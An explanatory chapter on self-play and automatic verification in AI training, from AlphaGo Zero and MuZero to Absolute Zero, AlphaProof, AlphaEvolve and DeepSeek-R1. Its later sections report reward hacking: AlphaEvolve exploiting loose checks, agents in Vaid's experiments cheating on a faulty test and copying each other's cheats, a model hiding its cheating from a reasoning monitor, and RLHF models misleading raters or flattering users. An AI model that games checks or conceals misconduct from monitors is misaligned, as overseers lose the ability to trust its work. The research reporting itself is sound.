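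In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The versions of AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero first learned to predict the moves of human players. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

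The program is now history, but its training loop is simple enough to follow in full, and newer methods still build on it.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that runs roughly as follows.

1. A neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs. One is a list p with a probability for each move. The other is a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win, where 1 means a certain win for the player to move and −1 a certain loss.
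2. A tree search tries out continuations. It follows 1,600 imagined lines of play from the position, using the network to suggest moves and to judge where they lead.
3. The program plays a move that the search tried often. Its opponent, which is the same program, does likewise.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimate towards the actual result. The new network then guides the next searches.

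At each point in an imagined line, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search has reached through move a. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move before the search tried any moves from s. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, Σ N(s, b) is the total for all moves b, and k is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move's count grows, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

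After the last line, the program chooses its move with probability proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature like the one in the chess experiment. During training, τ was 1 for the first 30 moves, to vary the games, and close to zero after that.

The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because positions often become easier to judge a few moves later. In Go, a network may miss that a group of stones is about to die but easily recognise that it is dead. With search, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the same network without it. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75 percent of games. Taken literally, the gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

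Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the network's estimate v with the result z, which is 1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. In the second term, π is the list of the search's probabilities, and πᵀ log p means multiplying each of them by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and adding up the products. With the minus sign, this term is smallest when p equals π. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant. This term keeps the parameters from growing large, which reduces the risk that the network memorises particular games.

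An example with invented numbers shows one update. Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and estimates v = 0.2. After 16 lines, the search has tried A eight times with an average of 0.05, B seven times with an average of 0.30, and C once with a result of −0.20. With k = 1, the values are

- A: 0.05 + 0.6 × 4/9 = 0.32
- B: 0.30 + 0.3 × 4/8 = 0.45
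- C: −0.20 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.00

so the next line starts with B. If the averages stay about the same, then after 100 lines the search will have tried A about 20 times, B 79 times and C once. At τ = 1 this gives π = (0.20, 0.79, 0.01). The network preferred A, but the search prefers B.

Suppose the player wins, so z = 1. Leaving out the last term, the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 for the estimate plus 1.08 for the moves, for a total of 1.72. A real update changes millions of parameters that all positions share. To keep the arithmetic short, this example adjusts the outputs directly, with a step size of 0.1. The estimate rises by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, to 0.36. The network calculates its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the update changes each score by 0.1 × (π − p), which is −0.040 for A, +0.049 for B and −0.009 for C. Turning the scores back into probabilities gives p = (0.582,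 0.318, 0.100), and the loss falls to 1.45.

The network still ranks A above B after this update, but after many similar updates B becomes its first guess. The next search can then start from B and use its computation to explore what follows.

The loop resembles DAgger, with search replacing the human expert. But the search depends on the network it trains, so the two could converge on the same wrong evaluation. The result z guards against this because the rules of the game determine it.

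### AlphaGo Zero's results

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, taking around 0.4 seconds per move. A new version of the network could generate training games only after winning more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the best version so far. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match. It used four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

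Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using games from an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3 percent of the moves, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero's network. But AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero's network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, although the team had given game results very little weight when training the human-based network.

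This is good evidence that self-play with search beats pure imitation at Go. It doesn't show that starting from human games is harmful, because the network trained on human games had no self-play afterwards. AlphaGo Master is a closer test. It learned from human games first, then used the same self-play method, and lost 89 games to 11 against a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days on 29 million games. But Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not be why it lost. The match therefore gives only limited support to Sutton's view that starting from human knowledge goes badly.

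"Zero" means that the program learned without human games, but the team did give it other human knowledge: the exact rules, a scoring method that works even when territory is unsettled, a network shaped like the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or mirroring a Go board changes nothing. The program rediscovered much of what Go players know, but in an unusual order. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are long capturing sequences, but the program learned them only late in its training.

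### What later systems changed

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which removed the parts of its predecessor that suited only Go. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) can end in draws, so AlphaZero's network estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning. Pawns move only forwards, so the team no longer used rotated and mirrored boards as extra training data. They also dropped the test matches between versions and kept updating a single network. All three games used the same settings, apart from the amount of random noise in the search, but the team trained a separate network for each game.

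AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's chips playing training games in parallel. In a later match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew 72. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero showed for the first time that a program could be both general and strong.

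AlphaZero's search still used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, find the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced all of this with a learned model. The model predicts only the reward, the promising moves and the likely outcome, which are what planning requires, and doesn't have to reproduce the board. The actual game still supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result, so the common description of MuZero as learning without the rules is true only of its lookahead.

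MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari games and beat the previous best system on 42. In Go, searching longer kept improving its play, even at a hundred times the search time used in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulated lines of play per move, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate.

A variant of MuZero improved data it already had by searching situations from recorded play again with its newest network, then training on the better choices it found. With about 39 days' worth of play per game, its median score was 731 percent of a human tester's, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier system with the same amount of play. Reusing data this way matters in slow or expensive environments, where an agent can't simply play many more games.

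People had still designed the learning rule, the formula that turns experience into changes in the network. DiscoRL, a system published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), learns this rule too. It replaces the formula with a second network that starts out random. Many agents, each in its own environment, use this second network to learn. At first they learn nothing useful from it, but the system adjusts it so that the agents earn more reward.

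The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody fixed in advance, and some of these turned out to be about large upcoming rewards. A rule learned on the Atari games also worked in unseen sets of games with different controls and images. This was a large advance on *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), whose rule was learned on toy problems and achieved only "non-trivial performance" on Atari. The 2025 rule matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks, but people still chose the environments and defined the rewards.

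### What self-play depends on

Go suited this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so moves simulated during search had the same effects as real ones. Games could be played quickly and harmlessly, and AlphaGo Zero played about 19 per second for three days. Every game also had a clear winner.

The opponent was also always about as strong as the learner. A beginner who plays only against champions loses every game, so they can't tell from the results which moves were better. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games at every level, from random to superhuman play.

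Training an agent to run a shop in this way would be much harder. No exact rules determine what customers will do, the agent can't practice running a shop 19 times per second, and the effect of a bad decision may take months to appear. MuZero learned a substitute for exact rules, but it still needed a great deal of play and a clear score.

### When strategies beat one another in a circle

Self-play can also fail in a game with exact rules and a clear winner. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock. Its successor learns to beat it by always playing paper, the next version plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55 percent test, but the program never gets better.

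The usual remedy is to train against a population of opponents that includes older versions of the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, paper gains 1 per game against rock alone. Paper is also the best reply to an even mix of the first two versions, rock and paper, but it gains only 0.5. If each new version joins the mix, the best reply gains 0.33 in the next round and 0.25 in the round after that. The mix gradually approaches one third of each move, which no strategy can beat on average.

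The real-time strategy game StarCraft II has similar circles. An early attack can beat a player who invests everything in economic growth, a strong defence can beat the early attack, and growth can beat a player who spends too much on defence. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the game's Grandmaster level in 2019, therefore trained in a league. Its main agents played against current and past versions of one another, while other agents, called exploiters, trained specifically to find their weaknesses. An exploiter that played poorly overall could still be useful if it found a strategy the main agents couldn't handle. League training takes much more computation than playing against a single copy, and it prepares the main agents only for the kinds of strategy that some agent in the league plays.

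Hidden information makes the problem worse. In poker, a player who always bluffs or never bluffs is easy to beat, so a good player has to bluff only some of the time. The MuZero paper notes that its method doesn't directly address such games.

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board, and they can play a perfect strategy without hiding their intentions. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect. But ratings based on self-play alone come out unrealistically high, so the team included matches against human players in its rating calculations. People later found unusual positions in which superhuman Go programs make elementary mistakes that self-play had evidently not taught them to avoid.

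### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can also compete against itself by having one copy set problems and another solve them. *SPADE* (2026) traces this approach back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, and to a 2017 experiment in which one agent proposed challenges for another. The best-known version for language models is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

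Every problem in Absolute Zero has three parts: a short program, an input and the output the program produces. For example, a program might remove duplicates from a list and sort the rest, turning the input 3, 1, 3 into the output 1, 3. The solver gets some of these parts and must work out the missing one. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples and a short description. In the last case, the system also tests the program on examples the solver hasn't seen, so a program that merely lists the known answers fails.

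A model can write a problem without supplying the answer, because running the problem's program produces it. This provides better training data than the model's own guesses, as search did in Go. Before accepting a problem, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky functions, and gives the same output when run twice.

The solver is rewarded for correct answers, while the problem-setter's reward depends on r, the solver's success rate over several attempts. The problem-setter's reward is 1 − r, except that it is zero if the solver always fails. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once and 0.5 for one it gets right four times. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver rarely solves.

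The reward serves the same purpose as the evenly matched opponent in Go. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar loop to agents that look up information with a search engine. As the solver improves, the problem-setter earns less for simple questions, so it learns to set harder ones.

With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code improved from an average of 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of programming and mathematics. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on human-written problems. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the practice problems involved code. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer test questions properly, which base models often do badly. A related model tuned in the usual way to follow instructions already scored 46.7.

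"Zero data" here means no human-written practice problems; the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) instead starts two networks from random numbers. One writes programs for a simple computer that can in principle run any program, and the other learns to predict the strings of data those programs produce. With more self-play, the second network became predictably better at predicting several kinds of natural data, although neither network had trained on any. This is an interesting proof of concept, but the network is still far from a useful language model.

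R-Zero, another 2025 system, sets mathematics problems in ordinary language. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), its problem-setter gets a higher reward when the solver is unsure of the answer and a lower one when it repeats itself. A program can't run a word problem to find the answer, so Agent0, which adds tools to the loop, treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Like low-temperature sampling, this backfires when most attempts make the same mistake, because training then reinforces it. The problem-setter's reward encourages harder problems, which increase this risk.

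Some successors bring in information from outside the model. SPICE writes questions and reference answers from documents. The system in *Learning What to Practice* records why the solver fails and writes new questions that target those causes, much as AlphaStar's exploiters looked for weaknesses in other agents.

Longer tasks raise another difficulty, because a problem-setter can't easily tell from the start what is possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) has the problem-setter explore AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, before choosing a task. The problem-setter then carries out the task and saves the final state of the apps. The solver starts from the same initial state with only a description of the task, and succeeds if it reaches the same final state. Every task is achievable because the problem-setter has already completed it, but this also means the problem-setter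 can't pose a task it is unable to complete. In Absolute Zero, it can write a program whose output it couldn't predict. The solver's job in *Explorer-Zero* may still be harder than the problem-setter's, since the solver has to deliberately reach a result that the problem-setter may have found while exploring.

A model with 30 billion parameters trained through self-play, without human-written tasks, completed 59.67 percent of AppWorld's test tasks, compared with 62.65 percent after training on human-written tasks. This is a strong result, because AppWorld's developers had spent five months producing its data. In all three environments tested, self-play followed by training on human-written tasks also worked better than training on those tasks alone. But people had still done much of the work by building the environments.

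### When progress stalls

The most common cause is easy to calculate. Many of these systems let the solver attempt a problem several times, compare the scores, and reinforce the attempts that did better than average. If every attempt gets the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. For G attempts that each succeed with probability p, Liu and colleagues give the chance of this as

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

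If a solver makes eight independent attempts at a problem, the chance that all of them fail is less than 1 percent when it succeeds half the time, 43 percent when it succeeds one time in ten, and 92 percent when it succeeds one time in a hundred. More attempts help, but the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate per attempt, so hard problems require a lot of compute.

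This is why Explorer-Zero rewards the problem-setter most for tasks that the solver completes half the time. It also gives the solver partial credit for failed attempts. The problem-setter saves the state of the apps at intermediate steps, and a failed attempt earns a share of the reward for each saved state it reached. Training can then favour a failed attempt that completes two of three steps over one that completes only one. Partial credit doesn't help if every attempt fails at the first step.

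A weak starting model is another cause. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and stopped improving early on problems like those it practiced on. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained 10.2 and 13.2 points and kept improving on such problems for longer. An 8-billion-parameter model from a different family, Llama, started at 16.0 points and gained only 3.2, so size is not the only factor. What a model learned in pretraining also seems to matter a great deal.

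Problems can also look more varied than they are. A problem-setter that is penalised for repeating itself may change the names and numbers but leave the solution the same, so the solver keeps practising one skill. Explorer-Zero guards against a version of this by rejecting tasks in which two steps have similar descriptions and the same effect on the environment. This check is possible because the environment records exactly what changed. With two word problems, somebody would have to judge whether the reasoning differs.

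*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out that most self-play with language models has stayed within code and mathematics, where automatic checks are available. Its system tries to extend self-play to detecting false statements in a model's answers. One model produces answers that are either faithful to a source or deliberately wrong, so each answer can be labeled by how it was made. A detector then learns to tell the two kinds apart. The labels' accuracy depends on how well the first model follows its instructions, since an answer meant to be faithful may contain an accidental error.

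## Checking new data without relying on human opinion

A model gains nothing from training on its own answers unless something separates the good ones from the bad. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 20 percent of the time. If a copy trains on all of these answers and imitates them perfectly, it will also be right 20 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, and the copy trains only on what the checker accepts. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 18 correct and 8 wrong, so 69 percent of the training data is correct. A second round raises this to 95 percent.

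If the checker accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, each round changes the odds of a correct answer as follows:

odds after = odds before × t/f.

A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has t/f = 1, so the model stays where it was.

### The gap between generating and verifying

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how hard it is to find a correct answer and how hard it is to recognise one. Someone looking for the prime factors of 8,051 could divide it by each prime in turn, and would succeed at the 23rd, 83. Someone who has the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the multiplication still takes a tiny fraction of a second, but finding the factors can take an enormous amount of computation. A model can therefore make many guesses at such a problem, even if most are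 wrong, and use multiplication to identify any that are correct.

For other claims, there is little or no gap between the work of checking an answer and the work of finding it. Adding up the distances is enough to check that a delivery route is shorter than 100 kilometres, but checking that no shorter route exists can take as much work as finding the shortest one. If the model that gave the answers also has to check them, it will tend to accept wrong ones for the same reasons it gave them. Then t and f are nearly equal, and training on the accepted answers achieves little.

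### Training without a check

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when nobody filters the data. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well, and their writing deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this deterioration *model collapse*.

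Rare words and facts disappear first. If a word makes up one in every thousand words, a random sample of a thousand words will miss it 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the word can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output. Real datasets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer words and facts. Facts that appear only once, which helped models reach new results in the experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues, are especially likely to be lost.

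Collapse depends heavily on throwing the real data away, which few developers would do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a simple case, fitting a linear formula to noisy data. Let E be the error after training on real data. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is nE. If the data accumulates instead, the error never exceeds

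(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × E = (π²/6) × E ≈ 1.64E.

The terms shrink because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The team found the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators.

Keeping real data prevents most of the damage but doesn't make the model better than its source, whereas a filter can. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues trained models on generated solutions to a matrix problem and on generated news summaries. Performance collapsed without filtering, but even an imperfect verifier could prevent this if it was good enough at telling better outputs from worse ones.

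### AlphaProof

AlphaProof has an almost perfect verifier because it writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof builds a proof with *tactics*, short commands that change what remains to be proved. In a proof that some prime number is at least n, a tactic might define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The remaining goal is then to show that p is at least n. When no goals remain, a small core program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

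Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a design much like AlphaGo Zero's. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, while a tree search tries the tactics in Lean. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into parts that need three and seven tactics, only the longer part counts, so the total reward is −7. This rewards the network for splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

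The training had four stages.

1. The network learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate people from about 300,000 examples in Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. Each example pairs the state of a proof with the tactic a person used next.
3. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translated each problem in many ways, producing about 80 million formal statements.
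4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. When Lean confirmed a proof or disproof, the steps became training data. The system discarded failed attempts.

These figures differ from Silver and Sutton's because Hubert and colleagues count single steps and problem statements, not whole proofs.

The translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement worth trying to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt just as reliably. AlphaProof also kept some real data throughout the fourth stage, with 10 percent of each training batch coming from Mathlib and 90 percent from AlphaProof's own successes.

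AlphaProof also trained on the hardest problems while trying to solve them. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on these along with the original. On past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved 33 percent with two minutes of search on one chip, 44 percent with 12 hours, and 58 percent with extra training averaging 500 chip-days per problem.

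At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which earned a silver-medal level and was one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. AI systems working in ordinary language reached gold-medal level a year later.

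Some of these problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98 percent for another, but only 7 percent for the hardest. A language model can guess freely when a reliable program removes most of the bad guesses.

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the automatic translator's first attempt was right 60 percent of the time, so experts translated the 2024 problems by hand. Hubert and colleagues also found faulty statements in an existing set of test problems. Some had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Such a mistake is harmless in practice problems, but it would make a claimed discovery worthless.

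### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, works on problems where solutions can be better or worse instead of just right or wrong. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts with a simple program and a function that scores programs, both supplied by the user. If the user wants the largest network with some property, for example, the function would run the program, check that the network it builds has the property, and return the network's size.

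AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and shows it to a language model, along with other good programs and their scores. The model proposes a change. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program, scores it and adds it to the database for later rounds. It starts with tests that need little computation, and skips the more demanding ones if a program is obviously bad. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that proves useful later. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse.

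The language model learns nothing from this. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a similar method that never trains the model on the problem. The improvements build up in the database, whereas AlphaProof becomes a better prover in general.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. The evaluation functions needed careful design. For example, in the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, numerical methods produce values such as 0.4999, which may or may not approximate an exact solution. The evaluation function therefore rounds each value to the nearest whole or half number before testing the solution.

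A score should also show when a program is getting closer to a solution. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every pair touches. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the touching pairs, which would score a near miss the same as two cylinders far apart. They also found that AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions, so human knowledge still mattered even with automatic scoring.

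### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied a simpler check to a general language model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on problems with checkable answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the resulting model, R1-Zero, was trained without the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Its rewards came only from fixed rules. One rule compared the final answer with a known answer or ran the model's code, and another checked that the response had the required format.

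As in many self-play systems, training compares several attempts at each problem. Each attempt gets a score, called its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

For example, if two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the others less likely, without anyone having to say which steps were good.

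The model's average share of correct attempts on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The exam's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. Checking answers the same way on a multiple-choice exam with four options would reward about a quarter of random guesses.

Checking a model's answers doesn't check its reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fixing this with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and a later stage of training on human preferences. These additions made the released model, R1, more useful, but they also reintroduced human judgement into the training.

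R1-Zero's check also needs an answer key, so R1-Zero can learn only from mathematics problems whose answers are already known, though it may find new ways to reach them. AlphaProof can learn from a problem that nobody has solved, because Lean checks the proof itself.

### When the check is wrong

A checker that is right most of the time can still cause training to reinforce wrong answers if it consistently accepts some of them. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are correct, and another 5 percent are wrong but use a trick that gets them accepted every time. If the checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers, each round of filtering multiplies the ratio of trick answers to correct ones by 1/0.9. After 14 rounds, trick answers outnumber correct ones. Ordinary mistakes have almost vanished by then, so the pass rate looks excellent. This is the simplest form of reward hacking, and it requires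 no intent to deceive.

AlphaEvolve has found several such tricks. Georgiev and colleagues report that it sometimes exploited checks that only approximated the real condition. For instance, if a check tests whether a function is positive everywhere by sampling only a thousand points, a program could pass with a function that dips below zero between them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) mentions programs that raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluation function mishandled.

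Reward hacking can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could submit an honest solution that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer.

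In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. A follow-up traced most of the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record did.

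Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the percentage of agents who cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

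Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. How much cheating spreads therefore depends on the model, although Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did.

An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one that the record had labelled accepted.

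Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no work was labelled "accepted". In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on a second problem.

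These effects are large, but the setting was narrow. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, most experiments used a single model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The models' weights were also fixed, so the agents copied what they read but learned nothing lasting. Vaid considers it an open question whether accepted cheats would cause lasting harm if they entered a training set. The selection arithmetic gives a reason to expect such harm, since training reinforces whatever passes the check.

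Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, a safeguard that Absolute Zero already applies to its solver's programs. Penalising cheating that a monitor detects is riskier, because the model may learn to hide it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's reasoning for cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing this in its reasoning.

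### Learning from human raters

Programs can't exactly check the results of many useful tasks, such as writing a moving essay or giving medical advice that suits a patient. For these tasks, developers have mostly relied on human raters, who compare pairs of answers. A network called a *reward model* learns to predict the raters' choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

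Training a model on human ratings can teach it to persuade the raters instead of doing the task better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models this way on difficult reading questions and programming problems, then had people judge the answers in a few minutes. The models did not get better at the tasks, but people approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

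A model can still become better than its raters, because the limit depends on what raters can recognise, not on what they can do. Someone who can't cook can still tell which of two soups tastes better. Random errors also tend to cancel out, as the players' blunders did in the chess experiment. If 101 raters each choose the better answer 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. A reward model trained on many comparisons benefits from the same averaging.

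*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models in place of people. The team trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training method encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they differed from the labels. That was far better than the weaker model, but worse than GPT-4 could do with correct labels. GPT-4 gained much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

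If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more ratings only teach the model that preference more precisely. Raters' ability therefore limits the model where they are consistently wrong, and training tends to produce answers that exploit those errors.

### Model graders and written criteria

Language models can grade far more answers than people can, but they also have blind spots. Grading is easier for them when a written list of criteria, often called a *rubric*, replaces a single overall grade. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might include advising the patient to call an ambulance and asking about shortness of breath. Checking whether an answer meets each criterion is easier than judging its overall quality, so a rubric widens the gap in difficulty between generating an answer and verifying it.

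In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used such lists to train a model on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best version scored up to about 30 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a grader's overall scores. But this training doesn't reward anything the list leaves out, so an answer that mentions every item in a confusing order could still get full marks.

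Graders can also explain what is wrong with an answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a right-or-wrong reward carries only one bit of information per attempt. A written critique can show where the error is. In their method, a model answers a question, receives a judge's critique and tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to give the improved answer on its first try, without the critique.

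That last step is important because users want a good answer the first time. When Song and colleagues simply rewarded the model over both attempts, it got better at using critiques, but its first answers hardly improved. Their method did better than standard reinforcement learning on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. The critiques help most when the model rarely succeeds unaided, because they let it learn from failed attempts. In creative writing, though, success still depends on a grader's taste.

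*DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, a review, describes a trade-off between fixed rules and learned graders. Fixed rules give clear rewards that are harder to exploit, but they miss qualities like tone, which learned graders can detect. DeepSeek's developers used rules alone while R1 was learning to reason and added learned preferences only in the final stage.

### Slow and expensive experiments

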